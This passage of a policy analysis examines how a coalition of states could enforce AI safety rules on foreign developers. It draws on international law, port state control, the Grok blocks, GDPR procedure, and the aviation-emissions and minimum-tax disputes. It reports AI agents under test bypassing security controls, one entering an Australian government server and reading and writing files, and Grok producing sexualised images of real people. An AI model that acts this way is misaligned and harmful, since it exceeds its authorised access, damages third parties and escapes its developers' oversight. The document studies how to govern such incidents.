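It would also be difficult to prove what the home state knew. The court in *Corfu Channel* said a state does not necessarily know about everything on its territory, but it allowed victim states to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because they can't investigate there. The court also ruled that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the channel for mines without permission, even though Britain wanted the mines as evidence. By the same logic, a coalition could not lawfully hack a developer's servers to find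 out what the home state knew.

Since the autumn of 2026, no government has been able to plausibly deny knowing the general risk from AI agents. OpenAI has said that its agents affected dozens of third parties by bypassing security controls or causing other problems, according to Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* A home state could reply that it knew of the general risk but not of the particular agent. An outside state can weaken that defence by formally warning the home government about a specific developer or practice.

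A home state may also argue that it had no power to act because its laws let companies test models as they like. This is a weak defence, because the legislature is part of the state and Article 3 prevents a government from using its own law to make a wrongful act lawful. The US government also had some practical power, since it forced two leading models offline in June 2026. A better defence is that nobody knows how to make AI agents reliably stay within their instructions, and due diligence requires only reasonable effort. But a government can still require companies to restrict agents' internet access and monitor test runs.

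Whether the United States failed to act is also open to dispute. ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026) reports that leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal risk controls and external audits, and that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several of them. International law lets governments choose their methods, so the United States could present the accord and the investigations as reasonable care. But Trump rejected new federal rules, and that decision would help an outside state's case if the voluntary controls failed and the same kind of accident happened again.

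Even if this argument is sound, it has two practical weaknesses. First, Article 14 treats a duty to prevent an event as breached only when the event occurs, so states could not use the argument to hold a government responsible for running a risk that has not yet led to harm. Second, a court is unlikely to hear it, because the International Court of Justice needs both states' consent and neither the United States nor China accepts its compulsory jurisdiction.

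### Countermeasures and their limits

A state wronged by another may respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break its obligations to the wrongdoer. It might, for example, suspend the other state's landing rights under an aviation treaty. A state can use retorsion, which is unfriendly but lawful conduct such as ending voluntary aid, without having been wronged. Much of what a coalition could do to developers is either retorsion or ordinary regulation, including banning government purchases from them where no trade agreement forbids it.

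Countermeasures have strict limits. Under Article 49, they must target the responsible state, although companies may lose business or even go bankrupt as a side effect. They must aim to make the state stop the wrong or repair the damage, and they should be reversible as far as possible. The International Law Commission adds that they may not aim to punish. The injured state must first ask the other to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. It cannot use force or violate fundamental human rights. It also needs the WTO's authorization before suspending WTO obligations over a breach of WTO rules.

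Article 51 of the Articles on State Responsibility requires countermeasures to be commensurate with the injury. A 1978 arbitration arose after France refused to let Pan Am switch passengers to a different-sized aircraft in London on flights from the American west coast to Paris. The United States responded by ordering the suspension of Air France flights to Los Angeles. This was economically harsher than the French measure, but the tribunal allowed it because it also considered the principle at stake. But the International Court of Justice found it disproportionate for Czechoslovakia to divert the Danube after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project. Disabling a home state's data centres in response to one small intrusion would be at least as hard to defend.

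The greatest difficulty for a coalition is that usually at most one member has been injured. Article 42 of the Articles on State Responsibility defines which states count as injured, and Article 48 gives some other states the right to complain if the duty protects a group's collective interest or is owed to the whole international community.

| Response to a home state's breach | Injured state | Other state with a collective interest |
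|---|---|---|
| Retorsion | Yes | Yes |
| Demand that the breach stop | Yes | Yes |
| Demand reparation | Yes, for itself | Yes, on behalf of the victims |
| Countermeasures | Yes, within the limits above | Unsettled |

The last cell is unsettled because governments could not agree on it. Article 54 preserves the right to take "lawful measures" but leaves open whether these include countermeasures. In one precedent, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and members of the European Community banned Argentine imports at Britain's request after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982. But in 2001 the International Law Commission found such practice sparse and saw no clearly recognised right to take such measures. Governments have continued to disagree about cyberspace, where in 2019 Estonia endorsed collective countermeasures and France rejected them.

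A coalition can't solve this by signing its own safety treaty. The treaty could make safety a collective interest among members, but a developer's home state that hadn't joined would owe them nothing under it. The members would do better to rely on retorsion and conditions of sale, which each can use without having suffered an injury.

### An agent under test enters another government's system

The Medicare break-in shows how these rules fit together. An OpenAI agent being tested in the United States entered an Australian government server. Australia clearly had the power to make a rule about this. Its Criminal Code prohibits unauthorised access to restricted data and covers conduct abroad with results in Australia.

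Convicting OpenAI would be much harder. Some experts want Australia to charge the company, according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). But the offence requires someone to intend the access and know it is unauthorised. In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, Sokhansanj (2026) identifies the same problem in hacking law generally, which assumes that a human intended the break-in. Australian law can attribute intention to a company whose culture tolerated the offence. But OpenAI would hold much of the evidence, and Australian police would need American help to compel the company to hand it over.

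A claim for the cost of investigating the break-in and securing the server looks more promising, since an American court could treat it as compensation under the *Huntington* test. Australia would probably have to prove negligence. The law professor Ryan Calo argues in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* that such incidents are easier to foresee now that they have begun to happen. That argument would help the victims of later incidents more than Australia, because the Medicare break-in came before the Hugging Face attack. Rossini (2026) warns in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that important gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

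The case against the US government is weak. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* notes that nothing suggests Washington ordered the intrusion, so Australia would have to rely on due diligence. Washington probably knew in June that AI agents could hack, but no public evidence shows that it knew about this test, and OpenAI itself seems to have found out only in August. The damage may also have been too slight. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent read non-public files and wrote others to an internal server, but that the government found no access to individual medical data.

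The answer could change if a government institute had run the test. EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (2026) says a state can violate another's sovereignty by infringing its territorial integrity or by interfering with inherently governmental functions. Governments still dispute whether sovereignty is a binding rule in itself, and it is unclear whether a violation requires intent. But if an agent from Britain's AI Security Institute entered a foreign ministry's server, Britain could not simply blame a private company. The institute is part of the British state, and under Article 7 a state is responsible for its officials' acts even when they exceed their instructions. Outside states that test dangerous agents may therefore face a more direct claim than the United States does over OpenAI.

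Countermeasures against the United States would be risky for Australia. Because the intrusion had ended, the countermeasures could only aim at reparation, and they would have to be small. If Australia took them and a tribunal later found that the United States had breached no duty, Australia would itself be the wrongdoer. The risk is greater in a crisis, when a government may have minutes rather than weeks to tell an accident from an attack. Australia's coalition partners would have an even weaker claim to take countermeasures unless the agent had also entered their systems.

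Domestic legislation is a safer option for Australia. ASPI reported in October that the government wanted AI companies to notify both the affected organisation and the Australian Signals Directorate when an agent goes rogue. A law like this can cover tests abroad that affect Australian systems. Australia can enforce it against any developer that wants to do business there, without proving that the US government did anything wrong.

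## How can several states act as one enforcer?

Several states can enforce one rule without giving power to an international body if each uses its own law in the same way. Maritime authorities in Europe and Canada have done this with foreign ships for decades. The country whose flag a merchant ship flies, known as the flag state, is mainly responsible for making sure the ship is safe. Some flag states register ships cheaply and check very little, but a country whose port the ship visits can also check it, which is called port state control. Paris MoU (2026), which coordinates these checks, describes them as a way to enforce the rules when both the owner and the flag state have failed to. A home state that tolerates an unsafe AI developer resembles a flag state that checks very little.

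### How port state control works

Fourteen European countries agreed in 1982 to coordinate their ship inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding. It now has 27 members, not counting Russia, which has been suspended since May 2022. The memorandum is a voluntary agreement between maritime authorities and gives them no new legal powers. Their inspectors apply shipping conventions that their countries have already joined.

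The members share a database called THETIS, which the European Maritime Safety Agency runs in Lisbon. They enter port calls and inspection results every day, so an inspector in Rotterdam can see what a colleague in Marseille found last month. BIMCO's *The Inspection Regime on Paris MoU* (2018) explains that the database helps select ships for inspection by giving each one points for its general features and history. A ship with five or more points is high-risk. Members inspect a high-risk ship again after about six months, while a low-risk ship can go two years or more between inspections.

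An inspector first boards the ship, reads its certificates and looks at its general condition. According to Compendium Coast and Sea (2018), a more detailed inspection follows only if this first look gives clear grounds for suspicion.

Under the rules reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (2019), the authority can detain a ship with a clearly hazardous fault until the crew has removed the danger. The owner has to pay for the inspection, or guarantee payment, before the ship can leave. The owner can appeal, but the ship stays in port during the appeal.

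Repeated detention leads to a ban from every member's ports. The memorandum recommends a ban after a third detention within 24 months if the ship's flag is on a "grey list", or within 36 months if the flag is on a "black list". The first ban lasts at least three months, the second 12 and the third 24. After that, a ship that still falls short loses access permanently. A ship that sails away in breach of an inspector's conditions also faces a ban.

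The grey and black lists come from the organisation's annual ranking of flags by how often members detained their ships over the previous three years. In the latest ranking, 40 flags are on the white list, 19 on the grey and 10 on the black. Members detained Cameroon's ships in 44 of 138 inspections and Norway's in 23 of 1,742. Two members, Latvia and Lithuania, are on the grey list. A bad ranking raises the risk score of every ship under that flag, so a careful owner has a reason to register elsewhere, and the flag state loses business.

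A flag state can't protect its ships by staying out of a convention. Under the rule of "no more favourable treatment", inspectors apply the same procedures to ships from countries that never joined. They inspect these ships more thoroughly because the ships lack the usual certificates. Inspectors may consider other documents, but the ship must be comparably safe. A coalition could treat developers from non-member states the same way. Accepting comparable evidence would also help the coalition in a trade dispute.

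### What the inspections achieve

Members carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025, about 45 a day, and found at least one fault in 60 percent of them, according to the Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026). They detained ships 688 times, in 4.18 percent of inspections, and issued 19 bans, up from 15 the year before.

The inspections do seem to get ships repaired. Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff studied Swedish inspections from 1996 to 2001 and found that reported faults fell by about 63 percent at a ship's next inspection. It is harder to show that inspections prevent accidents. In *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, the sister organisation for Asia and the Pacific cites a falling casualty rate, closely correlated with its detention rate, as proof of its success. But newer ships and better navigation could lower both rates without inspections. The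 detention rate in the Paris region is higher than before the pandemic, and the organisation there has not found a main cause.

### Where the comparison with ships fails

A ship has to enter port to unload, and an official can then stop it from leaving, but a developer can serve customers in Rotterdam from a data centre in Texas. The Paris organisation warns of substandard ships that pass through members' coastal waters without calling at a port, which puts them outside normal port state control inspections. An AI model that a company uses only internally is in a similar position. The closest equivalent to a port call is a model's release in the coalition's markets, so the coalition would have to do most of its checking before then.

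Port inspectors also enforce rules that most of the world has accepted. The memorandum lists 17 conventions and protocols on matters such as fire safety, pollution and crews' working conditions. Frontier AI has no comparable set of agreed standards, and a model's ability to help with a biological weapon is much harder to check than a fire door.

The system also depends on there being many ships. Members rank a flag only after 30 inspections, and they can ban one ship without causing shortages. There are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, so a coalition would have too few cases for a statistical ranking, and each ban would affect many of its members' citizens.

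Port state control also has very different targets from AI safety enforcement. The ten flags on the black list include Cameroon, Tanzania and the Comoros, while the United States and China are both on the white list. Port state control is therefore good evidence that a group of states can share inspections, but weak evidence that the group could enforce rules on a superpower.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

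In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed putting pressure directly on governments. A group of states would set up an International AI Organization to certify countries whose regulation of civilian AI met a common standard. Each country would still regulate its own developers. A government could fail certification because its rules were too lax or because it didn't enforce them.

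Certified states would ban imports of goods that contained AI from an uncertified country or had it in their supply chain. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to that country. Certification could require both bans, so that a state could not enjoy the benefits of membership while trading freely with outsiders. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest starting with a few major states and letting the trade rules draw in the rest.

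The plan borrows from the international bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and preventing money laundering. US aviation policy shows what might happen to a country that fails to meet such standards. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration lowered Mexico's safety rating after finding that its aviation regulator did not meet international standards. Mexican airlines kept their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, however safe each airline was. Mexico changed its law and regained its rating in September 2023.

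Certifying countries has an advantage for outside states, because a home government can inspect laboratories that they can't enter. If the home government did this well, outside states would need to do much less testing themselves. Certification would also give careful developers a reason to lobby their own government for better regulation.

But a coalition without the United States would have to be willing to refuse certification to the country that supplies most of its AI. A small coalition would usually be the more dependent side, as Mexico was when it needed access to American airports far more than the United States needed extra Mexican flights. A strict import ban would also punish the most careful American developer along with the most careless, and it could cover a German car if engineers had used an American model to design it.

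A compromise would be to certify the home state but decide on each developer separately. Models from a country with good regulation would get a short check, as ships with a low-risk profile do. Models from other countries would get the full set of tests, and any developer that passed could sell. Bad regulation at home would then delay a developer but wouldn't automatically shut it out.

### The Grok case

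The response to Grok in 2026 shows what happens when states act at about the same time without any joint procedure. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and built into his social network, X. In late December 2025, many users began asking it to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. A study by the research group AI Forensics found that just over half of the images of people it examined showed them in "minimal attire", and that most of those people appeared to be women (reported in Computer Weekly, *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, 2026). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexualised images of children.

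European authorities acted first, mostly by making inquiries. French ministers reported the images to prosecutors on 2 January. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it four days to explain itself. That week the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*.

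Three Asian governments then cut off access to Grok. Berry (2026) reported in *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* that Indonesia was the first country in the world to do so and Malaysia the second. The Philippines followed within a week.

| Country | Blocked in 2026 | Restored | What the company promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | 1 February | Written commitment to specific improvements |
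| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | Extra preventive and security measures |
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | A local version with no pornographic content |

The blocks lasted 22, 12 and 5 days, and all three were in force together for only about five days. Each government negotiated its own promise, and Indonesia's was the most careful. RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026) reports that access returned "conditionally". According to APSN (2026), a ministry official said the commitment was a basis for evaluation and not the end of supervision. Arab News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk’s Grok chatbot* reports that the ministry could suspend Grok again if it found violations.

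It is hard to know how much the blocks achieved. On 9 January, before any country had blocked Grok, X stopped it from posting images for non-paying users, though they could still make them in other ways. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Two countries had blocked Grok by then, but the British prime minister had also raised the possibility of banning X, and California, where xAI has its headquarters, opened an investigation that same day. Some users could still produce the images afterwards. None of the three Asian governments seems to have required an independent test showing that the problem was gone before restoring access.

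The formal investigations have taken much longer. Ofcom, which can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue or ask a court to block its service, opened one on 12 January (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). The Commission opened its own in late January. In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok had broken Canadian privacy law. But Ofcom reached its decision phase only in October, when Grok was still producing such images, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The Commission's case was still open on 3 December. Vergnolle notes that X's risk reports to the Commission had never mentioned Grok.

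The EU has since banned AI systems that make such images. National authorities and the EU AI Office share enforcement, and a breach can cost a company up to 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, The Brussels Times reports. The ban gives European regulators a clearer rule for the next case, but a ministry in Jakarta would still have to act on its own.

### The EU's data-protection procedure

The EU already has a procedure for cases in which many national regulators have a complaint against the same company. Under the GDPR, the data protection authority in the country where the company has its main European office leads the case. It investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together all the authorities, settles the dispute, normally by a two-thirds majority.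 The lead authority has to follow the Board's decision.

This has led to much tougher penalties. In a case about WhatsApp's privacy notices, the Irish authority proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Other authorities objected, the board told Ireland to reconsider, and Ireland fined WhatsApp €225 million in September 2021. Ireland also proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of Europeans' data to the United States, but after the board intervened, it fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023.

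The procedure's main weakness is that it is slow. The WhatsApp investigation began in December 2018, almost three years before the fine. An authority that can't wait may impose temporary measures on its own territory for up to three months. Norway did this in July 2023, when it banned Meta from targeting advertising based on Norwegians' behaviour on its services. Norway then took the case to the board, which extended the ban to the whole European Economic Area in October.

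The system of lead authorities applies only to companies with an office in the EU, so several regulators fined Clearview AI separately, and Italy could act alone against ChatGPT in 2023, before OpenAI opened its Dublin office. A coalition would need a procedure that also worked for developers with no local office, since they are the hardest to enforce rules against.

### Who decides, and who tests

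A coalition could give each developer a lead authority, chosen for its expertise and staff, and change that authority every few years. The EU chooses the lead authority by where a company has its European headquarters. This lets companies influence who regulates them, and many American technology companies have chosen Ireland. In the coalition, the lead authority would investigate, the other members would have a fixed time to object, and a two-thirds vote would settle disputes.

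Outside the EU, a foreign vote would not normally bind a national regulator. Each member would therefore need a law that let its regulator rely on the joint finding and issue its own order, which local courts could review. Passing these laws would take longer than issuing a declaration but would be much easier than agreeing a treaty that creates a powerful new agency. Members of the Paris Memorandum automatically accept a change to its annexes after three months unless one of them asks the committee to discuss it. A coalition should put its AI tests in a similar annex, because they will go out of date much faster than rules on lifeboats.

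Mutual recognition means that members accept a test by one approved institute as if they had done it themselves. Developers don't have to repeat the test in each country, and states with strong laws can use the results from states with strong laboratories. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute can test a model but can't order a developer to fix it, while the EU can issue such an order but has fewer experienced testers. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies they surveyed had the power to act on their own results, which matters less if another member can act on them.

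One careless institute could open every member's market to unsafe models. Before a country joins the Paris organisation, the organisation checks that it has ratified the relevant conventions and has enough trained inspectors, according to Paris MoU's *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*. A coalition could give every institute the same model with known faults and approve only the institutes that find them. It should also let any member with specific grounds for doubting a result ask for a second test. American and Chinese institutes could seek approval on the same terms.

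### Sharing confidential evidence

Port authorities can publish most of what they find because defects such as a broken fire door aren't confidential. But AI test results may contain trade secrets or instructions for a cyberattack, and many regulators can't legally pass such material to a foreign government. The EU and Switzerland solved a similar problem in competition law with a 2013 agreement that lets their authorities exchange confidential evidence without the company's consent if both are investigating the same or related conduct.

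An AI agreement would need to cover incidents as well as open investigations. Members could promise to tell each other about an incident and the kind of system involved within a day, and to share the technical details only with security-cleared staff. No member should be able to delay the first notice because a developer or its own ministry wants to keep the incident quiet. Members also need laws that give them incident information to share. In October 2026 Britain was still considering whether to require reporting of serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

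### When to act, and how to act together

States will be less tempted to excuse a popular company if they have agreed which breaches trigger restrictions. In shipping, a third detention within a set period is enough to justify banning a ship. A coalition can't wait for a frontier developer to make three dangerous mistakes, so its triggers would have to depend more on how serious the breach was. It could restrict a model if the developer refused access to testers for 30 days, released the model after it failed an agreed test, or concealed a serious incident.

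Honestly reporting an accident should not trigger enforcement. Under the Paris Memorandum, inspectors don't detain a ship for accidental damage if the owner has promptly reported the damage and is repairing it properly. A similar exception for AI would make it safer for a developer to admit that an agent had escaped from a test. The exception should not cover a developer that lets the same accident happen again.

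Members would also have to start their measures on the same day. In the Grok case, Indonesia's block began before the Philippines had acted and ended after the Philippines had given in, so the company never had to deal with the three governments as a group. Starting together is hard when one member's ministry can order a block overnight and another's regulator has to go to court. Slower members would need temporary powers, like those Norway used against Meta, to restrict a model while their normal procedures continued.

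### Fines and the way back

If five members each fined a developer 3 percent of its worldwide turnover for the same breach, the fines would total 15 percent. The developer's lawyers would argue, with good reason, that it was being punished five times for one offence. A single fine would be fairer, but members would have to agree on who got the money. Under the GDPR, the country whose authority imposes the fine keeps it. If Meta loses its appeal against the €1.2 billion fine, the money will go to Ireland, even though the Irish regulator had not wanted to fine the company.

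A coalition could first use the fine to pay for the investigation and the testing institutes, then divide the rest according to the developer's sales in each country. The member where the developer has its bank accounts would collect the money for everyone. Small countries would get little money, but they would get tests they could not have paid for themselves. Members should settle the shares before the first case, since agreeing will be much harder once they know who stands to gain.

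The rules for ending a restriction affect whether developers comply in the first place. In the earlier example, a four-week ban left defiance slightly cheaper than the $1 billion cost of complying. A three-month minimum, like that for a ship's first ban, would raise the expected cost of defiance to $1.29 billion, making it cheaper to comply from the start. The coalition's own customers would also lose access to the model for three months, so a minimum period makes most sense for deliberate or repeated breaches.

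An approved institute should then test the repaired model, and all members should restore access together if it passes. If one member could reopen its market early in return for a private promise, the developer would only need to persuade the member that most wanted its product back. The coalition should also adopt Indonesia's condition, which would let it keep checking the model after access returned and suspend it again without starting a new case.

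## What happens when the home government tolerates or protects the breach?

A home government has powers over a developer that a coalition lacks, so it matters a great deal whether that government helps, does nothing or gets in the way. If it knows of a breach and could stop it but doesn't, the breach is tolerated non-compliance. The government may then be legally responsible for any resulting harm, though a court is unlikely to hear the case. Outside states more urgently need to know why the government hasn't acted, because they should respond differently to one that lacks the power to stop a developer than to one that is protecting it.

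### Unable, unwilling, shielding or retaliating

A government is unable to act if it has no law that covers the breach or no staff to investigate it. It is unwilling if it could act but chooses not to. It shields its companies if it forbids them to obey the coalition's rules or forbids its courts to enforce those rules. It retaliates if it penalizes the outside states. A government can do several of these at once.

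| Position | Evidence for it | What the coalition can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Unable | It accepts the evidence and asks for help or new powers | Share test results and experts, and set a date for reviewing progress |
| Unwilling | It has used the same power for other purposes, and ignores a formal warning | Make safety a condition of sale, and work with other authorities in the home state |
| Shielding | A law or order against compliance, or a refusal to let documents leave the country | Use measures that need nothing from the home state, such as procurement rules and blocking |
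| Retaliating | Tariffs, visa bans or supply cuts that officials link to enforcement | Limit the rule to the coalition's own territory, and prepare for the cost |

The simplest way to tell whether a home government is unable or unwilling to act is to give it good evidence of a breach, offer technical help and see what it does. Its past conduct is also evidence. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could get a dangerous model taken offline. It has some excuse for not requiring ordinary safety tests, because no comprehensive federal law governs AI development, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). An executive order of 2 June set up only a voluntary framework, in which companies would let the government see their most capable models 30 days before release, rather than the 90 days originally planned. But the administration has opposed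 binding safety requirements, according to The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, so it is unwilling as well as short of powers.

A shield law makes a developer pay a penalty at home for complying abroad. In the earlier example, the developer could pay $1 billion to comply with the cheaper rule, or defy it and expect to lose $2.34 billion. If its home state fined it more than $1.34 billion for complying, defying the rule would cost less than complying.

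Retaliation by the home government puts pressure on the coalition. A developer that expects tariffs to deter the members from excluding it has less reason to obey even a rule that is easy to comply with.

### The home government's case

Americans can vote out the people who regulate American companies, but they have no vote for the European Commission. If a rule made in Brussels changes a model that a Californian company sells in Texas, Americans have to live with a decision made by people they didn't elect. Australians can reply that they had no vote on the rules for the OpenAI test that broke into their government's server. The democratic objection is strongest when a coalition regulates research inside the home state, and weakest when it sets conditions for sales to its own citizens.

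A second complaint is that the burden is unequal. Nagrath reports that 12 developers have probably trained a model above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and that seven of them are American and one is European. As in trade law, an unequal effect doesn't by itself show that the EU chose its threshold to hurt American developers.

Nagrath has a stronger point about fines based on total turnover. Basing them on AI revenue instead would be fairer, but it would cut Microsoft's maximum fine from about $8.5 billion to about $390 million, which would be too small to enforce even the $1 billion rule.

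Some European politicians have added to the suspicion about motives. Townhall's *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), an opinion piece on a conservative American site, says that France's Europe minister, Benjamin Haddad, described a large fine on Google as "a new revenue stream" for the EU budget. A coalition that spent its fines on testing institutes would be harder to accuse of regulating for money.

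The most influential argument in Washington concerns China. Nagrath argues that Chinese companies sell so little in Europe that they avoid most of the cost of its rules, and can spend the savings on research and on winning customers in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. But they also forgo most of the revenue that American companies earn in Europe, so their advantage is smaller than it sounds. A rule that cost $1 billion would take less than 2 percent of the example developer's $60 billion in revenue. Delay is a more serious worry, since a government that believes it is in a race may see a three-month wait for test results as a strategic loss.

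Nagrath recommends simpler rules and closer cooperation with Washington, which leaves room to negotiate. A coalition could, for instance, accept American tests in place of its own. A deal would be harder to reach with a government that objected to any foreign condition.

### The EU's emissions charge on foreign flights

The EU's attempt to charge foreign airlines for their carbon emissions shows that a coalition can win in court and still fail to enforce its rules. From January 2012, every airline using EU airports had to hold permits for the carbon dioxide its planes emitted. The requirement covered the whole flight, so an American airline flying from San Francisco to London needed permits for its emissions over Nevada and the Atlantic as well as over Britain. Airlines got most of their permits free, and the Commission expected the scheme to add no more than about €12 to a long-haul ticket.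 An airline with too few permits faced a fine of €100 for each tonne not covered and, as a last resort, a ban from EU airports.

American airlines sued, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2011 that the scheme was lawful because it applied only to planes that landed at or took off from EU airports. The EU had also offered to exempt flights arriving from countries that adopted equivalent measures.

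Most of the airlines then complied. In May 2012 the Commission said only ten had failed to report their emissions for the previous year, eight of them Chinese and two Indian. The resistance came from governments. China had barred its airlines from joining the scheme without permission, and 23 countries, including the United States, China, India and Russia, had signed a list of possible countermeasures in Moscow in February. Airbus, which said that China was holding up orders for its planes, joined several European airlines in asking their governments for a compromise.

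On 12 November 2012 the Commission announced that it would suspend the charge for flights between Europe and the rest of the world, saying this would give the UN's aviation agency a year to agree on a global scheme. Two weeks later President Obama signed a shield law, which the Senate had passed unanimously, that let his transport secretary forbid American airlines to take part in the EU's scheme.

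The UN agency adopted a weaker scheme in 2016, which requires airlines to offset only the growth in their emissions above a baseline. The EU has repeatedly extended its suspension, and a 2023 law kept it in place until the end of 2026. Flights within Europe, including those of foreign airlines, have stayed in the EU scheme throughout.

The EU had a large market, a favourable ruling and companies that mostly obeyed, but it backed down after China threatened a European manufacturer that had nothing to do with the charge. An AI coalition might face fewer hostile governments, since most frontier developers are based in just two countries, but those two are also the most able to hurt its exporters.

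### The global minimum tax

The global minimum tax went further than the aviation scheme, because its designers tried to make a home government's refusal pointless. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that multinational groups with revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15 percent tax on their profits in each country. If a group paid less somewhere, governments could collect the difference in this order:

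1. The country where the group earned the profit could charge a top-up tax itself.
2. If it didn't, the country of the group's parent company could collect the money.
3. If the parent's country didn't either, other countries where the group operated could collect it, dividing the sum according to its employees and physical assets in each.

Suppose a company earns €1 billion in a country with no profits tax, and its home government does nothing. Ignoring some deductions, the missing tax is €150 million. If 60 percent of the company's relevant staff and assets are in one participating country and 40 percent are in another, the first collects €90 million and the second €60 million. The company saves nothing from its home government's leniency, and that government loses money it could have collected itself.

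President Biden's administration supported the agreement, but Congress never adopted it. In January 2025 President Trump declared that it had no force in the United States. That May, the House of Representatives passed a bill to raise taxes by up to 20 percentage points on companies and investors from countries that used the third step or taxed digital services. In June the other G7 governments agreed to exempt groups with an American parent company from the second and third steps, and the US Treasury secretary asked Congress to drop the proposed tax increase. Nearly 150 countries and jurisdictions accepted the exemption in January 2026.

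The American position had some merit, because the United States already had its own minimum tax on companies' foreign profits, though it calculated the tax differently. The other governments also kept the first step, so France can still top up the tax on profits that an American company earns in France. As with flights, the outside states gave up the part of the rule that applied abroad and kept the part that applied at home.

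The retreat came quickly, which is discouraging for a coalition. The threat of a tax on investors was enough to cause it, before EU countries had ever applied the third step to profits that American groups earned in the United States. They had begun to use the step only in 2025, and a temporary exemption covered those profits.

The tax design is still worth borrowing. If the home government had required an adequate test, a coalition could accept it; otherwise, the coalition could test the model itself at the developer's expense. However, one country can collect tax in place of another without anyone's help, but no coalition member can take over the home government's power to enter a laboratory.

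### Brazil and X

Brazil won a dispute with a single company operating in its own territory. Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of its Supreme Court, had ordered X to block accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking Brazilian democracy. X refused, and in August 2024 it closed its Brazilian office, saying that Moraes had threatened its representative with arrest. Moraes gave X 24 hours to name a new representative, then ordered internet providers to block the site. Anyone who used a virtual private network to reach it risked a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day. Moraes also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet business controlled by X's owner, Elon Musk, and took money from both companies to pay X's fines.

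X complied within weeks, appointing a representative, blocking the accounts and paying fines of about 28.6 million reais ($5 million). Brazilians could use X again on 8 October, 39 days after the order. The ban worked because X had more than 20 million users in Brazil and could meet the court's demands without redesigning its product.

The United States responded later, under a new president. In July 2025 it cancelled the visas of Moraes and other justices, then froze any assets he had in the country. Trump announced tariffs of 50 percent on many Brazilian goods. He mainly objected to Brazil trying his ally, former president Jair Bolsonaro, for plotting a coup, but he also complained about court orders against American social media. The court convicted Bolsonaro in September anyway. By the end of the year the United States had lifted the sanctions on Moraes and removed the extra tariffs on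 coffee and beef.

A second round followed in 2026. After the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs in February, the administration turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against "unreasonable" foreign practices after an investigation. On 1 June the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) ruled against Brazil on six subjects, including ethanol, deforestation and electronic payments. On digital trade, USTR (2026) complained that Brazilian courts had fined social media companies, restricted their access to bank accounts and shut down a site. CM Trade Law's *USTR finds certain Brazilian practices in six issue areas actionable* (2026) connects this finding to the ban on X, which means that the measures that had made X comply were now grounds for a tariff.

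The tariff, announced on 15 July, was 25 percent. USTR's *Fact Sheet* exempts beef, orange juice, aircraft and energy products, among others, partly to avoid shortages in the United States. Veja's *Seção 301* lists ethanol, farm machinery and paper among the goods subject to it. On 25 November, USTR also proposed a 10 percent duty on finished aircraft, according to The Straits Times' *US proposes surprise new tariffs on Brazil imports*. That duty would affect the aircraft manufacturer Embraer, which had no part in the dispute with X.

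No one can say how much of this Brazil would have avoided by leaving X alone. Bolsonaro's trial mattered more in 2025, and the six subjects of the 2026 ruling would have given Washington plenty to complain about even without X. But *Brazil Sees Big Tech Motive in US Jet Tariff* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that Brazil's government sees the November plan as pressure over its digital rules and its payment system, Pix, and says it will not yield. The government expects the lower house to vote by the end of the year on a bill that would regulate competition among large digital companies.

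Brazil's experience shows that a state can force a foreign company to comply within weeks and still face retaliation almost two years later. That retaliation harms the state's exporters, even though a court or regulator made the decision.

### What Washington can use now

Tariffs are the most developed American instrument. On 23 July 2026 the EU fined Google €890 million under its competition rules for large platforms. The next day Trump promised a Section 301 investigation and high tariffs, according to *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (冯, 2026). Yan Guangpu, a trade expert quoted there, observes that such tariffs tend to hit industries unrelated to the original dispute. But in late November, Townhall was still urging Trump to formally open the investigation.

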